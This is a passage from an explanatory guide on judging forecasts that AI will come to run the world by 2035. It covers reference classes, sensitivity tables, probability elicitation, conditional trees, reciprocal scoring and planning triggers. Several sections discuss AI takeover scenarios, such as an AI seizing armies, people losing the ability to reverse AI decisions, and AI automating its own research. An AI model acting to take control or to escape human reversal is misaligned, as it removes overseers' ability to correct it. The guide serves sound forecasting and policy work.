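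The numbers are arbitrary, and someone who thinks 90 days is too short can choose another figure, as long as they do it now. McCaslin and colleagues also had their question writers imagine events that would produce a wrong yes or a wrong no. The test here could give a wrong yes if some governments are too badly run to reorganise anything in 90 days, with or without AI. It would give a wrong no if an AI seized the world's armies but left hiring and interest rates to people, so anyone who mainly fears a sudden seizure would need a separate version.

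### 2. Decide whether it concerns capability, deployment or control

The reworded prediction claims that AI makes most of the decisions (deployment) and that people cannot take them back (control). It assumes that AI is capable of making those decisions. Benchmark scores and time horizons are evidence only for that assumption, so a speaker who cites nothing else has not supported either claim.

The speaker may mean only that AI will do most office work better than people by 2035. Like most published forecasts of AGI, that is a forecast of capability, and it could come true even if people kept all the powers they have now. The reader would then have to reword the prediction from scratch, using a test of skill instead of the 90-day limit.

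### 3. Choose two or three reference classes

The table shows how far apart the base rates for machines running the world can lie.

| Past cases | What happened | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Major technologies, from writing to the internet | None of, say, 20 came to govern people | About 5%, with no deadline |
| Disputed borders and secession movements in Tetlock's study | 9 of 40 led to a change within 25 years | About 9% within nine years |
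| Large mammals that encountered humans | Many species died out | Perhaps more than 50%, but over thousands of years |

The 5% comes from Laplace's rule, which gives a 1/22 chance of success in the next case after 20 failures. The 9% assumes that the risk of a border change was constant over the 25 years.

None of these classes fits well. Earlier technologies did not make decisions, a border dispute affects one region rather than half of the world economy, and the mammals had not designed the humans. Even within one class, the base rate depends heavily on which cases are counted. Tetlock and colleagues found a base rate of 12% for new nuclear powers because they asked only about plausible candidates. Three countries became nuclear powers during the study, so if it had covered all 200 or so countries, the rate would have been about 1.5%.

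Base rates give starting points from 5% to more than 50%, so they cannot settle whether machines will run the world, but a reader can still use them to question the person making a prediction. Someone who is confident about 2035 is probably relying on a comparison like the one with mammals, and should be able to explain why it is better than the comparison with earlier technologies.

### 4. Find the assumption that moves the date most

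A reader can split the path to the predicted event into stages, choose a low, middle and high value for each, then change one value at a time. With the middle values in the table below, machines would run the world in 2055.

| Assumption | Low, middle and high values | Resulting date if only this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Year when AI can make the decisions well | 2032, 2040, 2057 | 2047 to 2072 |
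| Years until organisations hand most of them over | 2, 10, 30 | 2047 to 2075 |
| Further years until people cannot take them back | 1, 5, 15 | 2051 to 2065 |

The low date for capability is the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system, and the high date is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect for AGI. Thirty years is about how long American factories took to benefit from electricity. The other values are guesses, and another reader might choose different ones.

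The three low values add up to 2035. On these assumptions, the prediction comes true only if AI improves as fast as Metaculus forecasters expect, organisations hand over most decisions within two years, and people lose the ability to take them back a year later. The stages could overlap, which would bring the date forward, but a speaker who defends 2035 by discussing only AI progress leaves out the other two assumptions.

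The time organisations take to hand over decisions has the widest range here, and it may be the hardest to estimate. Sarma and colleagues think new evidence may not settle the dispute about how fast AI spreads through the economy. The rapid uptake of ChatGPT suggests barriers to adoption are low. The lack of large economic effects so far could mean the barriers are high, or only that it is too early to see such effects. Some people argue that a very capable AI would remove the barriers itself. If so, faster progress in capability would shorten the handover too, and changing one assumption at a time would underestimate how early the date could be.

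### 5. Ask for a probability and a range

Someone who predicts an event "by 2035" may be almost certain it will happen, or may think a one in five chance is alarming enough to warn about. Adding a word such as "likely" does not make the odds much clearer. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and replaced their numerical probabilities with broad categories that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. This consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and not only those with extreme probabilities or short deadlines.

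Someone who predicts that machines will run the world should give the chance that it happens by 2035, the year by which it has a 50% chance of happening, and the chance that it never happens. Suppose the answers are 10% by 2035, 50% by 2060 and 25% for never. These answers are consistent and worrying, but they mean the speaker thinks the claim "machines will run the world by 2035" is probably false.

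A reader can also ask the speaker both how likely the event is by a given year and how many years it will take to reach a given probability. When AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, the first question produced much later dates than the second. If the speaker's two answers differ by decades, neither deserves much weight.

### 6. Check the speaker's record and interests

A useful track record consists of dated forecasts, with probabilities, that someone else has scored, including the ones that failed. Many speakers have no such record, so a reader can judge only their arguments.

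Even a good record may not apply to the prediction in question. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on precise questions about next year but badly calibrated on vague ones about AGI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. Tetlock's nuclear experts had forecast the risk of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years better than other people, at least judging by the fact that no war happened. But the experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years at 29%, and the others put it at 30%. These long-range forecasts were so close that knowing who had the better record did not help anyone choose between them.

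The interests of the speaker and of whoever paid for the evidence matter too. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this, and it became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. This is a good reason to wait for tests by people with no stake in the result, though it does not show that o3's score was wrong.

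### 7. Name events that would separate the rival views

Tetlock and colleagues complain that both sides in the dispute over long-range forecasting can explain away almost any result. Neither side has stated how likely it thought each result was, or how far a surprise would change its mind. People who argue about AI can avoid this by choosing an event that could happen in the next one to three years and writing down how likely it would be if each view were correct.

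For the prediction about 2035, the fast view is that people are losing control quickly enough for it to come true, and the slow view is that they will keep control for decades. A suitable event might be that, by the end of 2028, a national regulator reports that a large bank, insurer or hospital group could not return its AI's decisions to people within 90 days. Suppose the fast view gives this a 60% chance and the slow view gives it 20%. (Both figures are invented, and a reader would have to get real ones from people who hold the views.) The rule for updating a belief is

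new odds = old odds × (chance on the fast view ÷ chance on the slow view)

Someone who gives the fast view a 30% chance has odds of 3 to 7. If the event happens, the odds are multiplied by 60/20, or 3, and become 9 to 7. The probability of the fast view rises to 9/16, or about 56%.

If the event does not happen, the ratio is 40/80, or one half. The odds become 3 to 14, and the belief falls to 3/17, or 18%. An honest reader accepts this fall as readily as the rise. Given the reader's initial beliefs, the event has a 32% chance of happening (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%). A fall is therefore more likely than a rise, but it would be smaller, and the average belief across the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 30%.

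An event that both views expect is almost useless as evidence. If the fast view gave a new benchmark record a 90% chance and the slow view gave it 85%, seeing it would raise belief in the fast view only from 30% to 31%. Several events can add up if each is new evidence. Two separate events, each three times as likely under the fast view as under the slow one, would raise that belief from 30% to 79%. If the second event is bound to follow from the first, it should not change the belief any further.

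The event must also be observable. If no regulator runs drills, a lack of failed drills does not support the slow view, so the wording should cover real breakdowns too.

### Conditional trees

Good events for step 7 are hard to think of. McCaslin and colleagues developed *conditional trees* as a systematic way to search for them. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named an event that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would change this estimate a lot. Assuming that it had happened, they named another for about 2050 and another for about 2070, giving a new estimate each time.

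The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then helped measure the *value of information* for some of these questions, meaning how much learning the answer would change a person's belief on average. In the example from step 7, the answer would move the belief up or down by about 17 percentage points on average. An event that would raise the belief from 30% to 90%, but had only a 1% chance of happening, would be a poor test because learning whether it happened would move the belief by only about one point on average.

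McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with a deadline of 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. If there were no real difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time. The question about frozen assets and blocked votes came second overall, and worried experts also ranked it in their top half. A question about language models playing chess scored almost zero.

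The advantage is large, but the evidence for it is thin. Only seven or eight people rated the questions, they were mostly sceptical about the danger from AI, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. Their ratings show how much they expect to change their minds, and nobody can check before 2030 whether they will. The method also takes a lot of work. Even the answer to the best question, which has a deadline of 2050, would remove only about 6% of the raters' uncertainty, so one event is unlikely to settle the argument.

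The choice of events also depends on whom one asks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project with worried and sceptical participants, the two groups mostly differed on which questions were most informative. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities are constantly discussed, but they would not have changed many minds. Asking both sides for events is therefore better than picking a benchmark because its scores are easy to find. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast four of the most informative questions from the interviews. These questions are meant as signs of extinction, so someone interested in machine dominance would have to build a new tree.

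### Reciprocal scoring

A forecaster who predicts something about 2100 will probably never be rewarded for being right. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests paying forecasters to predict one another's forecasts instead. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into two separate groups, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. This gives forecasters a reason to study the question carefully, because doing so helps them guess what other careful people will conclude.

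The method can fail if none of the forecasters does the research. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics in the next century. They could all do the research and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any. In both cases, nobody could gain by changing only their own answer. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, zero is no longer a good answer.

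The payment can also push people away from their real opinion. Suppose a forecaster cares about being close to the truth with weight *α* and about being close to the group with weight *π*, and she dislikes squared errors of both kinds. Her own estimate is *T*, and she expects the group to say *G*. Her best forecast is

(*αT* + *πG*) / (*α* + *π*)

If a forecaster's own estimate is 20%, she expects the group to say 10%, and the weights are equal, she should say 15%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with good records have little reason to expect bias from others with good records, so *T* and *G* should be nearly the same. This seems doubtful for AI taking control, since well-informed people have given dates as far apart as 2045 and 2450.

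In June 2021 the researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. A random third competed to be closest to the actual results, another third competed to be closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the rest could win money only by lottery. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the group trying to match the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group trying to match the actual results.

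The experiment, which has not been peer reviewed, is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. It is much weaker evidence that the method works for predictions about 2035, because all the questions had answers within a month and superforecasters are known to be good at that kind of question. A panel could agree about machine dominance and be wrong, and the payments would then reward everyone who shared the mistake. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock support the method but accept that its gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

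### Where the tests can mislead

Some forecasts help bring about what they predict. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip companies began to plan around this pace and feared falling behind it. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted by Sarma and colleagues. Confident forecasts of AGI may work the same way by attracting money and talent.

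A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If the 2035 prediction led governments to require annual drills and enough trained staff, the answer to the 90-day test would be no partly because people had taken the prediction seriously. The speaker should therefore give one probability if governments do nothing and another if they act. This is also more useful to a minister, who cannot tell from a single 20% chance whether any policy would change it.

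Short tests tend to favour people who predict no change. Suppose an event happens for the first time in the tenth year. A forecaster who gave it 0% every year would have a perfect Brier score of 0 for the first nine years, while one who gave it 10% every year would have a score of 0.01. After the tenth year, their averages would be 0.10 and 0.09, and the first forecaster would fall behind. A nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking of Tetlock's nuclear experts in the same way. A good score from quiet years is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict a sharp break. A forecaster who has correctly predicted a major change deserves more attention.

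Benchmarks lose their value as tests. In 2020 the model GPT-3 scored about 43% on the MMLU exam questions, where human experts score about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and so many later models scored in the high 80s that the test could hardly distinguish between them. Developers may also accidentally train a model on the test questions. When researchers removed one of the possible answers from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing answer correctly 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before. If the event in step 7 is a benchmark score, the score should come from a test whose questions developers have never seen.

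### Planning without knowing the date

People who must make decisions cannot wait for all these tests to produce an answer. Sarma and colleagues advise governments and companies to plan for several possible futures and agree on signs that would make them reconsider. Readers can judge this advice by the arguments for it, but the study's factual claims deserve an extra check. Language models drafted most of its text and sometimes invented references and got facts wrong. The researchers corrected the mistakes they found, but they may have missed others.

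Some preparations are worth making whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring government staff who can test AI systems. Others make sense only for certain dates, and planners should say which. Sarma and colleagues also want different policies to respond to different evidence. Security measures should respond to a model's abilities before it is released, because a model that can help design a dangerous virus is a threat as soon as it exists. Help for workers can wait for measurable job losses, but governments need years to build the programmes to provide it.

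But preparing for an early date has drawbacks. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. People can also justify almost any amount of spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners reconsider any plan that assumes a late date. But the researchers warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and crossed many other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of these alone led to a dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance and tend to dispute its meaning once AI has crossed it. The warning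 is reasonable, but a trigger that requires only a discussion may achieve very little.

A more serious objection is that triggers may come too late. Sarma and colleagues accept that the evidence could become clear only after the time to act has passed. AI might speed up research inside a company before outsiders notice, because companies hold the best data on this. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. If that share kept rising as fast as it had over the previous six months, it would pass half in about six more months, which is barely enough time to pass a law. A gradual handover might not set off a trigger, because no single step looks dramatic.

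Planners can reduce this danger by choosing a trigger that leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a car insurer would need three years to train enough assessors to handle its claims without AI. If it waits until it can no longer manage without the AI, it will depend on it for at least three more years. It should start training new assessors while it still has enough experienced ones to do the work and teach them.
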